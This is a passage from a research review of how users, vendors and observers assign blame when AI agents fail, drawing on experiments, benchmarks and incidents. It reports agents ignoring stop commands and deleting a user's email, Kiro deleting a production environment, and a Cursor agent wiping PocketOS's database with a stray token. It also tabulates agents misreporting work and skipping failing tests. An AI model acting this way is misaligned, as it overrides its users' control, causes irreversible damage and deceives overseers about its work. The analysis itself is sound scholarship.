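| Juror B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. Juror B scaled up the shares of the deployer, user and victim in proportion. Juror C gave more to the user and victim and reduced the deployer's share. In 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or victim. But that figure includes jurors like B, who kept the balance among the other three parties. Only 27% shifted more blame to the user or victim than proportional scaling would have. Which figure matters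 depends on whether the deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does, a position that Nguyen and colleagues discuss without fully endorsing.

Jurors who thought AI had more of a mind did not clearly blame it more. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with perceived planning and self-control and 0.11 with perceived feelings, and neither differed significantly from zero. In Dawtry and Callan's first study, the correlation between a robot's perceived mental abilities and its blame was about 0.40. But these jurors had rated the AI products they use in daily life, not the AI in the scenario, which makes a weak correlation more likely.

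### What written scenarios can show about users

Written scenarios let researchers change one detail and see how judgements respond, which would be difficult with real failures. Participants are also given the facts. In the bank experiments, they read that investigators had confirmed the hack and that the AI had chosen it, so they only had to weigh the causes and intentions described. The Boston traveller, by contrast, has to work out whether the agent saw the session time before deciding whether it should have acted on it. Scenarios can therefore show how people assign blame once they know what happened, but not how well they establish what happened.

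Dawtry and Callan raise a related concern about studies in which a machine faces an explicit moral dilemma. In real accidents, observers often cannot tell whether a robot's choice led to the harm, and many robot accidents resemble accidents with ordinary machinery. It can be just as hard to tell whether an AI agent's choice caused a booking to fail.

The kind of harm also limits the comparison. Carro and Lagnado's medium-agency AI deliberately committed a crime, which puts it on the intentional path, so its 74 points don't estimate the blame for a careless booking. The accidents in the robot and mock-juror studies are closer to a failed errand, but they involved injuries, fraud or lost property rather than an inconvenience. Participants also judged strangers and had nothing of their own at stake.

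People do blame machines that cause them a loss. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanlike robot called Robovie miscounted participants' scores in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65% said in interviews that it was at least partly to blame. But those participants could check Robovie's count against what they had found, whereas a user often sees only the agent's result.

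## When do users fault their own instructions?

A user who sees only the agent's result has one other piece of evidence, the request they wrote. They can reread it, notice something it left out and conclude that they caused the failure. Sometimes they are right, but almost every request leaves something out, including requests that succeed, so finding a gap does not show that it caused the failure.

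### Why requests are underspecified

People leave things out because explaining everything takes time, and because they often don't know which details the agent will need. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort the missing information into four kinds:

- the goal, meaning what the agent should produce
- constraints, such as the budget for "a reasonable flight"
- inputs, such as which of several files to use
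- context, such as who belongs to "the team"

A colleague can often fill these gaps from shared experience. An agent can do so only if the information is somewhere it can look.

Some gaps in instructions only become apparent during the work. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured details in database and coding tasks, then gave agents a way to ask about them. One task was to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, with no definition of how short a quick stop was. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. Users write their requests before the work starts, so they may not see these gaps either.

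### Why a failed request looks vague afterwards

After a failure, the user knows which detail mattered. The Boston traveller who missed the 10 a.m. session can see that the request should have mentioned it. Before the trip, the session time was one of many facts the request left out, along with the hotel's address and the size of the traveller's suitcase. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Outcome bias, a related error, is judging a decision by its result, even the part that was due to luck.

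Luck can decide whether a vague request works. Pu and colleagues removed details from office tasks to make 233 underspecified versions, and had agents attempt each one several times. The agents always failed on 146 versions, reliably succeeded on 15, and had mixed results on 54. The remaining 18 had turned into different tasks. These proportions don't apply to everyday requests, because the researchers favoured removing details that seemed important. But for the 54 versions with mixed results, a user would probably call the request vague only after a failure, since a success would give them no reason to reread it.

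Users cannot tell by rereading their instructions whether those instructions were at fault, because a gap looks the same whether or not a competent agent would have filled it or asked about it.

### Three questions about the request

The user can ask whether a competent person with the same request and the same access to files and websites would also have gone wrong. To avoid hindsight bias, the user can show the request to a colleague who doesn't know what happened and ask what they would have done.

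*Could the agent have detected the gap in its instructions?* Trinh and colleagues say that an experienced engineer given a vague specification works out what they can resolve alone. The engineer asks if a requirement has dozens of equally plausible readings and the wrong choice would waste hours. An agent that finds several sessions on a conference's opening day has a similar reason to ask which one the user means. An unstated rule is harder to detect, because the request may look complete without it.

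*Was asking worth the interruption?* Questions interrupt the user and hold up the work. For a flight, that matters little compared with the price of a wrong ticket, as long as the agent asks before paying. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value by giving agents the missing information at set points during a task. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of tool-use tasks.

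| When the information arrived | Goal was missing | Input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 50% of the way through | 44% | 36% |
| 90% of the way through | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The samples were small, but the pattern suggests that an agent should ask about an unclear goal almost immediately. When an input was missing, an answer near the end was worse than no answer. The same probably applies when a user remembers a detail halfway through and sends it to the agent.

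The instructions are most clearly at fault when a competent person would also have gone wrong and had no good reason to ask.

### How much wording matters

An experiment with an older image generator found that wording had a large effect. According to MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models*, researchers asked nearly 1,900 people to recreate a picture by typing prompts into OpenAI's DALL-E. They randomly gave each person DALL-E 2, the more advanced DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model secretly rewrote the prompts. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best 20% earned a bonus.

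People using the standard DALL-E 3 matched the target picture more closely than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. About half of the improvement came from the better model and half from the changed prompts. This split applies only to the gain from a newer model, so it does not mean that users cause half of all bad results. The participants could also compare every attempt with the target picture and quickly learn which words worked, whereas someone who delegates a booking usually gets one result.

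Secretly rewriting users' prompts made performance 58% worse than with the standard DALL-E 3, because the rewrites often added details or changed the user's meaning. Those users could easily have blamed their own prompts for a fault in the software.

Agents also do much worse when requests lack important details. In Pu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 solved each of 100 tool-use tasks at least once in three attempts when the requests were complete. It solved 47% with details removed, and 78% when it could also question a simulated user. The drop is this large partly because the researchers chose tasks that this model and two others could already solve, and half of the underspecified versions were ones on which agents had always failed.

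An agent also has to recognize when to ask. On Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, four models solved 86–91% with complete information, but only 5–39% when they had to decide what to ask. On the coding tasks, they went from 67–85% to 1–9%. The test was strict because each task had three to five gaps and the agent had to resolve all of them. Still, a simulated colleague would have answered any relevant question, so much of the fault lay with the agents.

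Models differ widely in how often they ask clarifying questions. In 300 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through, which is late to ask about an unclear goal.

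*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something vague or missing, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and kept to its rules, including any the request had not stated. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column estimates what the success rate would have been if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions.

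| Problem with the request | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
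| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

In these results, agents failed 80.6% of the time when the request lacked context and 23.5% of the time when it was complete. If leaving out information never turns a failure into a success, roughly 29% of the failures with missing context (23.5 ÷ 80.6) would have happened even with a complete request. A user who reread those requests would still find a real omission in each one.

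When rules were left out of the instructions, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but none of the finished work followed the missing rules. For example, one scheduling request had lost its statement that certain information was off limits. A user might receive a good schedule and never learn what the agent had opened to produce it. The instructions deserve more of the blame in such cases because the agents had little sign that a rule was missing. Still, a careful human assistant might have avoided confidential records without being told.

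The software around the model also affected how often agents asked questions. On average, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs with three of the four programs that Huang and colleagues tried, and in 26.6% with the fourth. The same incomplete request may therefore lead to a question in one product and a wrong guess in another.

### Ignored instructions and rewritten ones

Many users complain that they gave clear instructions and the agent ignored them. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts by 82,951 users, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight communities that lean towards coding. A language model found 4,367 posts about agents that departed from what their users expected, and extracted 6,623 failures from them. The researchers' classification, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

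| Group | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports work it did not do |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Changes files outside the task |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Flatters the user or sounds too certain |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Skips failing tests to make the code appear to pass |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
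| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals other customers' details |

Agents ignored explicit instructions in 863 instances (13.0%). Only running on without progress was more common (15.4%). In another 11.5%, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. Adherence failures fell from 31.4% of instances to 20.7% over the period, possibly because models got better at following instructions.

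The Reddit data cannot show how often users were at fault, because the researchers excluded those cases. They told the language model that the subject of a failure is "always the agent, not the user", and instructed it to leave out posts where it was unclear whether the agent had failed. The 13.0% figure also relies on users' own accounts of how explicit they had been. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, counted an instruction as broken only if the developer had stated it literally in the conversation. Even so, its labelling rules advised against guessing at causes that the conversation did not support.

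Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. When asked for an example of something going wrong, only 36 participants described a specific delegation failure. Each participant then read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories, which helped them remember more. In 187 of the 365 responses to the scenarios, the participant had experienced that kind of failure. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it.

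Among survey participants who had experienced the failure, changing the instructions was the most common longer-term fix, at 36% of the changes they described. Other fixes included restricting the agent's permissions and checking its work by hand.

Users who changed their instructions after a failure may still have blamed the agent. The survey asked about changes "in how you work with agents", which invited answers about the users' own behaviour. Users can rewrite a prompt in a minute but cannot retrain the model, so they may change the prompt because it is the part they can control, in Weiner's sense. After an agent overstepped its task, one participant began stating limits much more explicitly and checking every change instead of "trusting the agent's summary". That looks more like distrust of the agent than self-blame. Users who reword prompts out of habit may also keep doing so when the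 wording was never the problem.

### Self-blame and the "skill issue" charge

Interviews offer more direct evidence of self-blame. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 students used the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. When Copilot did not find what they wanted, they often blamed themselves, believing a more specific or otherwise better prompt would have worked.

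These users thought that phrasing mattered a great deal, and many expected the same question to get the same answer later unless Copilot's sources changed. Those beliefs made it natural to blame their prompts for bad answers. But language models can give different answers to identical prompts, so some of the bad answers may have been due to chance.

The students also disagreed about what a good prompt looks like. Some included as much detail as possible, while others kept their prompts short or split the task into parts. They had learned to write prompts mostly through trial and error, friends and social media, and none mentioned using the vendor's guidance. Without an agreed standard, a user can nearly always think of another prompt they should have tried.

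Seymour and colleagues did not test whether better prompts would have worked or report how often participants blamed themselves. The students used an older chatbot for short tasks, and thinking aloud to an interviewer may have made them more self-critical. It is unclear whether people blame themselves as readily when an agent fails at a long task.

Among developers, the people who blame a user's instructions are often not the user. They may call the failure a "skill issue", internet slang for a failure that supposedly reflects the user's lack of ability. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenarios in which an AI had behaved badly towards someone. In every scenario, some participants faulted the human, and those who knew more about AI often pointed to poor prompting. One said that the person "did not give clear parameters". Others blamed the AI's programmer. The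 participants already knew that the conversation had gone badly, so hindsight may have made the missing parameters seem more obvious than they were.

Users' instructions do cause some failures. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) used interviews and developers' conversations with AI to examine problems in AI-written code. Where the cause was clear, it traced 70 problems to the prompt and 116 to the model. Of the 70, 43 came from incomplete requirements, 24 from ambiguity and 3 from wrong instructions. All the developers interviewed admitted that their prompting had caused some problems. The count may still overstate users' share of the blame, since a question from the AI could have prevented some of the problems traced to incomplete or ambiguous prompts.

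In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) also conclude that working well with coding agents is a skill, and they argue that seniority does not reliably provide it. They surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 at work.

However, they describe the skill as largely undocumented, which makes it harder to fault individuals for lacking it. They cite an analysis of 238 instruction files that developers wrote for agents, more than 99% of which departed from recommended practice in at least one way. If nearly all such files have flaws, including those behind successful tasks, then finding a flaw after a failure is weak evidence that the flaw caused it.

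The charge also fails to explain cases where the agent did not follow clear instructions. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, 24 of the 116 problems traced to the model were of this kind. Skill may explain why one developer gets better results than another from the same agent, but the agent is still at fault when it ignores what a developer wrote.

### Summer Yue's "rookie mistake"

In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) reports for Fortune that Summer Yue's agent deleted her email after she had told it to wait for approval, and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". Her instruction was sound. A competent assistant would have understood it without needing to ask anything.

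Yue also told the agent to stop while it was deleting messages. Screenshots described in Willison show her writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within three minutes. The agent carried on, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. An older instruction to be proactive, which she may have missed, would not excuse the agent's failure to stop.

The phrase "rookie mistake" came from a user on X, quoted by Windows Central, who asked Yue whether she had been "intentionally testing its guardrails" or had made such a mistake. The user didn't suggest that the agent might be at fault, and Yue chose the second option. If her mistake was to trust the agent with a real inbox, that would be a reason to limit its access, not to reword the request.

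The agent also admitted fault and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Neither admission identifies the cause. If the software lost the instruction, as Yue believed, it could do so again despite the agent's promise.

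## When is failure put down to outside services, permissions or chance?

An agent can do careful work on a clear request and still fail because a login is blocked, a permission is wrong or a flight runs late. People seldom blame these causes. In Furlough, Stokes and Gillan's robot scenarios, participants blamed the environment least.

### How the environment fails without an error message

A website can turn an agent away without returning an error. In a hypothetical version of the Boston booking, a blocked login could produce an ordinary sign-in page, which the agent's software would record as a successful request. The agent would then look for flights on that page and find none.

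| Fault | What the agent receives | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked login | A sign-in page instead of the user's member fares | A more expensive ticket |
| Changed web page | A search form without its old "arrive by" box | A flight that lands too late |
| Rate limit (a cap on requests) | The first 20 of 60 flights, then a refusal | "This was the cheapest flight" |
| Stale data | Last week's timetable | An arrival time of 8:15 a.m. |
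| Over-broad access | Nothing unusual, because every command works | Nothing, until the agent changes something it should not have |

The agent is partly at fault in some of these cases. After the refusal at 20 flights, it should have told the user that the list was incomplete. With the old timetable, it had no such sign that anything was wrong.

The fault can also lie with a company the user has never dealt with. The Pragmatic Engineer reports, in a 2026 note added to *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), that Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, the hosting service that PocketOS used, on 20 May 2026, which took Railway offline. If an agent had been publishing a website through Railway that day, the user would have seen only a failed task.

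### Why the environment gets too little blame, or too much

In Malle and colleagues' path model, an observer looks for a person or group that caused the event. An outdated timetable does not point to anyone in particular, but the user knows that the agent chose the flight. The user may also never think of the real cause. Under Bayes' rule, a cause with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so someone who has never heard of rate limits cannot come to suspect one.

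The environment can get too much blame for a similar reason. A user who says the site must have been down avoids criticizing their own request, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. A vendor can likewise blame a website or the customer's settings, and so can the agent in its report.

Blaming a permission usually means blaming a person, because somebody granted it, stored it or failed to narrow it. Experiments show that people also hold a delegate responsible for outcomes due to chance, even though nobody controls them.

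### Paying for somebody else's bad luck

Judging a decision by its result is often reasonable. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent picked a flight that is late 5% of the time, and a 20% chance that it picked one that is late 30% of the time. If the flight is late, the probability that the agent picked the worse one rises from 20% to 60% (0.06 ÷ 0.10). But if the user can see which flight the agent picked and how often it is late, the delay is no further evidence about the quality of the choice, and thinking less of the choice because of the delay is outcome bias.

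Economists have tested this with real money. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), delegates chose between a lottery and a sure payment on a client's behalf. Economists call the two parties a principal and an agent, but "client" and "delegate" avoid confusion with AI agents. In one round, the lottery offered a 25% chance of $30 and otherwise paid nothing, while the sure payment was $9. The client saw the delegate's choice, and then everyone watched a four-sided die being rolled to decide the lottery.

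The client then divided up to $15 between the delegate and another delegate picked at random. The money came from the experimenters, and clients could not keep any they didn't give away. No pair met twice, and one randomly selected round determined everyone's earnings. In total, 554 students took part, including those in two later versions where giving cost the client money. They earned $25 on average.

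The table shows how much more clients paid a delegate when the die made the delegate's choice look good, after adjusting for the client's winnings and the quality of the choice.

| Client's cost for each $1 given | Delegate chose the lottery | Delegate chose the sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.42 | $1.67 |
| $0.33 | $1.72 | $1.07 |
| $1.00 | $2.51 | $0.79 |

The last column is the clearest evidence, because a client whose delegate took the sure payment received the same amount whatever the die roll. Clients still paid the delegate less when the lottery would have won. Similarly, a user might rate an agent lower for booking a reliable direct flight after learning that the cheaper connecting flight also arrived on time.

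Disappointment alone does not explain the result. In the version where giving was free, clients who paid their own delegate less gave more to the other one, so they were not just feeling ungenerous. They also rewarded good decisions, paying about 49 cents more for each extra dollar in a choice's expected value, though luck also affected what they paid.

In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) let clients see how much effort a delegate had made. The client began with $7 and could win $6 more if a six-sided die landed on a winning number. The client started with one winning number. The delegate started with $13 and could buy the client up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. After seeing how many the delegate had bought and how the die had landed, the client could cut the delegate's earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar cut.

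With the delegate's spending held constant, clients took $0.67 more from the delegate after a loss than after a win. Each extra number that a delegate bought reduced the punishment by $0.36, so an unlucky roll increased the punishment about as much as buying two fewer numbers. In another version, clients chose the punishment before they learned the result, and each extra number reduced it by $0.57. This suggests that knowing the result distracts people from effort, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

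Independent judges also punished bad luck. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the roll and had to pay for any punishment out of their own $3.50. They took $0.28 more after a loss and $0.20 less for each number bought. Relative to effort, luck influenced them about as much as it did the clients, so a manager who reviews an employee's failed agent task may be no less biased than the employee.

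### Why people punish luck they can see

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit of paying for results from situations in which effort is hidden. If the client cannot see whether the delegate studied the options, the client should pay only when the choice turns out well, because otherwise the delegate has no reason to study them. A choice turns out well if the delegate chose the lottery and it won, or avoided it and it lost. An unlucky delegate therefore gets nothing, even if the client is sure that they did the work.

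This model also predicts the relative size of the two rewards. If the lottery wins with probability q, the payment for choosing a winning lottery should be (1 − q)/q times the payment for avoiding a losing one. That ratio is 3 when q is 25% and 1 when q is 50%. In the experiment, the ratio fell as q rose, which is suggestive evidence for the model, though based on only eight rounds.

Brownback and Kuhn found that luck also changes what people believe about a delegate. They showed 100 other people one of a delegate's 13 rounds and offered $1 for correctly guessing how many numbers the delegate bought per round on average. Guesses were 0.16 higher after a win than after a loss, although the guessers could see how many numbers the delegate had bought in that round and the die revealed nothing about the other rounds. Each additional number bought in the round they saw raised the guess by 0.46.

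*Why Blame?*, the University of Melbourne's summary of the first experiment, draws the "dismal lesson" that we may sometimes need to hold people responsible for events they cannot control. This makes less sense for an AI agent, which has no pay to lose and won't check a timetable more carefully because its user was angry about the last delay. Its developer might take more care if enough customers leave. Blaming people for bad luck can also backfire. When clients punished delegates who had already bought all four numbers, the delegates bought fewer in the next round.

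### Luck when the delegate is an AI

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer found that people generally blamed AI agents about as much as they blamed humans or companies. The exception was that people blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it was lucky and caused none, which Stuart and Kneer call an inverse outcome effect. Their preferred explanation is that people want to avoid a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can properly answer. If so, actual harm may make people look for a human to hold responsible.

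*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) found that people who had better outcomes while working with an agent rated it as more able, benevolent and honest than people who had worse outcomes with the same agent. The difference in outcomes came from the users' own behaviour. This finding may differ from the earlier result on blame for harm because it concerns people's general opinion of the agent.

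Neither experiment is a direct equivalent of the die rolls, in which clients saw a chance event and then paid for their verdict. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) comes close. After a success or a failure, participants could raise or lower the pay of the person who had decided to delegate the work to a machine or another human. However, they rewarded or punished that person, not the machine.

AI agents can also misread chance, which matters because some of them write lessons from past tasks to use later. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 artificial tasks, each with two tools, one of which had a clearly better record over at least 180 runs. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed because of a temporary error, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then received the lesson and the full record, and chose a tool for the next run.

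Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with that lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note. Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure can signal a continuing fault. When the record stated that failures were independent, which rules out that justification, the effect was 4 percentage points, compared with 18 when it did not. Six models showed the effect clearly, but it was small or absent in the five Anthropic and OpenAI models. A user's agent might therefore stop using a good travel site after one brief outage, and the user would have no obvious way to know why.

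### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error".

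In its own statement on 20 February, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon did not say there whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem.

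According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineer had not needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

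If all these details are correct, the outage had several causes.

| Condition | What could have prevented the outage | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | A less drastic repair | Kiro's developers |
| The engineer's role allowed the deletion | A narrower role, under which AWS would have refused the command | Whoever set up the role |
| The engineer let Kiro proceed | Stopping Kiro before the deletion | The engineer |
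| No second person had to approve | A reviewer who rejected the plan | AWS management |

Both accounts can be true, because the Financial Times's sources described the agent's choice and Amazon described the permission that let it take effect. Changing either one would have kept the service running, so each has a responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. The accounts differ on which one fell short of a standard. Amazon treated the role's broad permissions as the departure from normal practice. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", which puts the fault in how the company used the tool.

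Amazon's point about other tools shows that the role was dangerous, but it does not rule out Kiro as a cause. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but might have been much less likely to. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 would have tried this repair, compared with one agent in 100. The role's broad permissions would be a cause in both cases, but using the agent would have made the outage ten times as likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but the statement gave no error rates.

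"User error" is also an odd name for a misconfigured role. It suggests that the engineer made a mistake, but if the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known, and someone else may have set them. It is also unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off Kiro's approval requests. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which The Decoder argues is hard to reconcile with simple user error. A company may reasonably add a check after an employee's mistake, but the new rule does suggest that a second reviewer could have helped.

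Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, distinguishes between people authorizing a task and software checking whether each operation is permitted. Kiro may have had permission for every command it ran, although nobody had authorized it to decide that deleting a live environment was the right repair. On this view, an adequate permission check can still allow a result that no one approved.

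### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 led to a similar dispute, this time between companies. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News), Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential did not match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, but the command also deleted the live database and made its backups unavailable.

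| Who spoke | Who or what they blamed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder | Railway and the agent | The deletion needed no confirmation, and the agent acted on its own initiative |
| Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive | A "rogue customer AI" | The customer had given it a token with full permissions |
| The agent, when Crane questioned it | Itself | It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system |

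ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no reply from either, so the position of the agent's vendors is missing.

Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent for the data loss, according to the AI Incident Database. Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the original data, so one command deleted both. Cooper also concedes a fault on Railway's side, since the agent used an older route into the system that lacked the delay Railway applied to other deletions.

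Other people blamed Crane. The Daily WTF questioned why PocketOS had stored the token in its code, where the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. On Railway's forum, in a thread called *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said that customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a key "in a random file like this guy did", but it also called for tokens with narrower permissions. The criticism of Crane is fair but incomplete, since he says that Railway never warned him how much the token allowed.

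The agent's statement is the least useful of the three as evidence, because a model generated it after the event in answer to an angry question. Its content is still plausible, and it points to a fault in the agent, since a competent engineer would have checked what the command covered before running it.

The outcome also depended on Railway's separate off-site disaster backups, which none of the decisions in the table affected. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact, and Crane then praised Cooper for having "stepped in fast". Without those backups, PocketOS would have lost three months of bookings, and people would probably have judged everyone involved more harshly, even though the agent's command, the stored token and the missing confirmation step would have been the same.

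Later retellings have changed the facts. In November, Smith (2026) wrote in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, deleted the database and then looked for the backups to delete them too. Crane and Railway both say the token was for Railway and that a single command deleted everything, including the backups. Smith's version makes the agent seem more determined, and readers who relied on it would miss that Railway chose to store the backups with the data.

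### What the parties had to gain

Amazon had more than one interest in how people explained the Kiro outage. It sells Kiro by subscription, employs the engineer and runs the service that failed. According to Engadget, its managers had also set a goal for 80% of staff developers to use the tool every week. An explanation of "user error" avoided hurting the product by blaming Kiro, or drawing attention to management's role by blaming the lack of review. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may also have had an interest, since people under pressure to use a tool have a reason to criticize it. They spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge how much they knew.

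Three weeks later, Amazon issued a second public correction, about outages of the Amazon.com shop. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a critical commentary from Last Week in AWS, dates it to 11 March. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its own systems had allowed a "user error to have broader impact than it should have". Amazon thus attributed the problem to both a person's mistake and a weakness in its systems, which is closer to how such failures usually happen.

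Companies do not always blame the customer or the employee. Engadget notes that Amazon attributed a 15-hour outage in October 2025 to a bug in its own automation software. After Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's systems in 2024, the head of Google Cloud publicly took the blame, which The Pragmatic Engineer called rare. An explanation that serves a company's interests is worth checking, but it may still be true.

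Safety failures also help companies sell safety products. Two days after Crane's post about the deletion, Cooper wrote on X that Railway had been working on a product called "Guardrails" and that it "should be very topical". Smith's article draws on an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells controls on what agents can access, and suggests that AppViewX's product would have stopped the deletion. Both companies may be right that better controls are needed, but each gains if customers think the main problem is the one it can fix.

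The companies involved often also control the evidence. In one version of Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, delegates could decide whether to show the client the die before the client chose a punishment. They revealed 85% of the wins but 46% of the losses. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem of the Kiro outage, according to The Decoder. Such a document could show who set up the role and whether anyone approved the deletion, but the public argument in February relied on statements from the company and its anonymous employees.

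## How does misplaced blame change trust and later delegation?

After a task fails, users decide what to do differently based on what they blame. If they blame the wrong cause, they change something that was working and leave the real fault in place. Each of the three possible causes can be mistaken for either of the other two, so there are six such errors. The table applies them to the Boston booking, assuming each failure had only one cause.

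| True cause | Blamed cause | What the user now believes | Next act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored the session time | Instructions | "My request was unclear" | Rewords the request again and again | The agent still ignores the time on some runs |
| Agent ignored the session time | Environment | "The travel site was wrong" | Repeats the task on another site | The agent makes the same mistake |
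| Request left out the session time | Agent | "This agent is careless" | Drops the agent | A capable agent goes unused, and its replacement gets the same request |
| Request left out the session time | Environment | "The airline must have changed the flight" | Repeats the same request | It fails again whenever the cheapest flight is a late one |
| Timetable was outdated | Agent | "Agents can't read timetables" | Books by hand | The user relies on the same wrong timetable |
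| Timetable was outdated | Instructions | "I should have been stricter about the time" | Adds more detail | It fails until the site corrects the timetable |

Some of these errors correct themselves sooner than others. Repeating an unchanged request at least produces new evidence, whereas dropping the agent produces none.

A user who keeps rewording a request may also wrongly conclude that a new wording fixed the problem. Suppose the agent ignores arrival times on half its runs, whatever the request says. The chance that at least one of the user's next three versions succeeds is then 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The user will probably keep the version that happened to work, and it will fail on about half of their later bookings.

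Delegating less after a failure is sometimes reasonable, though. If an agent really does ignore arrival times, it makes sense to book by hand. A study can therefore show that blame reduces delegation without showing that the blame was misplaced.

### From blame to trust

Trust is a willingness to depend on somebody who could let you down, whereas delegation is an action. A user may distrust an agent but delegate to it anyway because they are short of time, or trust it and still do a quick task themselves.

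Weiner's three dimensions can connect blame with trust. *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair* (Tomlinson and Mayer, 2009) starts from an older account that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. It proposes that the repair of trust after a bad outcome depends on what the injured person sees as its cause, including whether that cause is internal, controllable and stable. The paper presents a theory of trust between people and does not test how users treat software.

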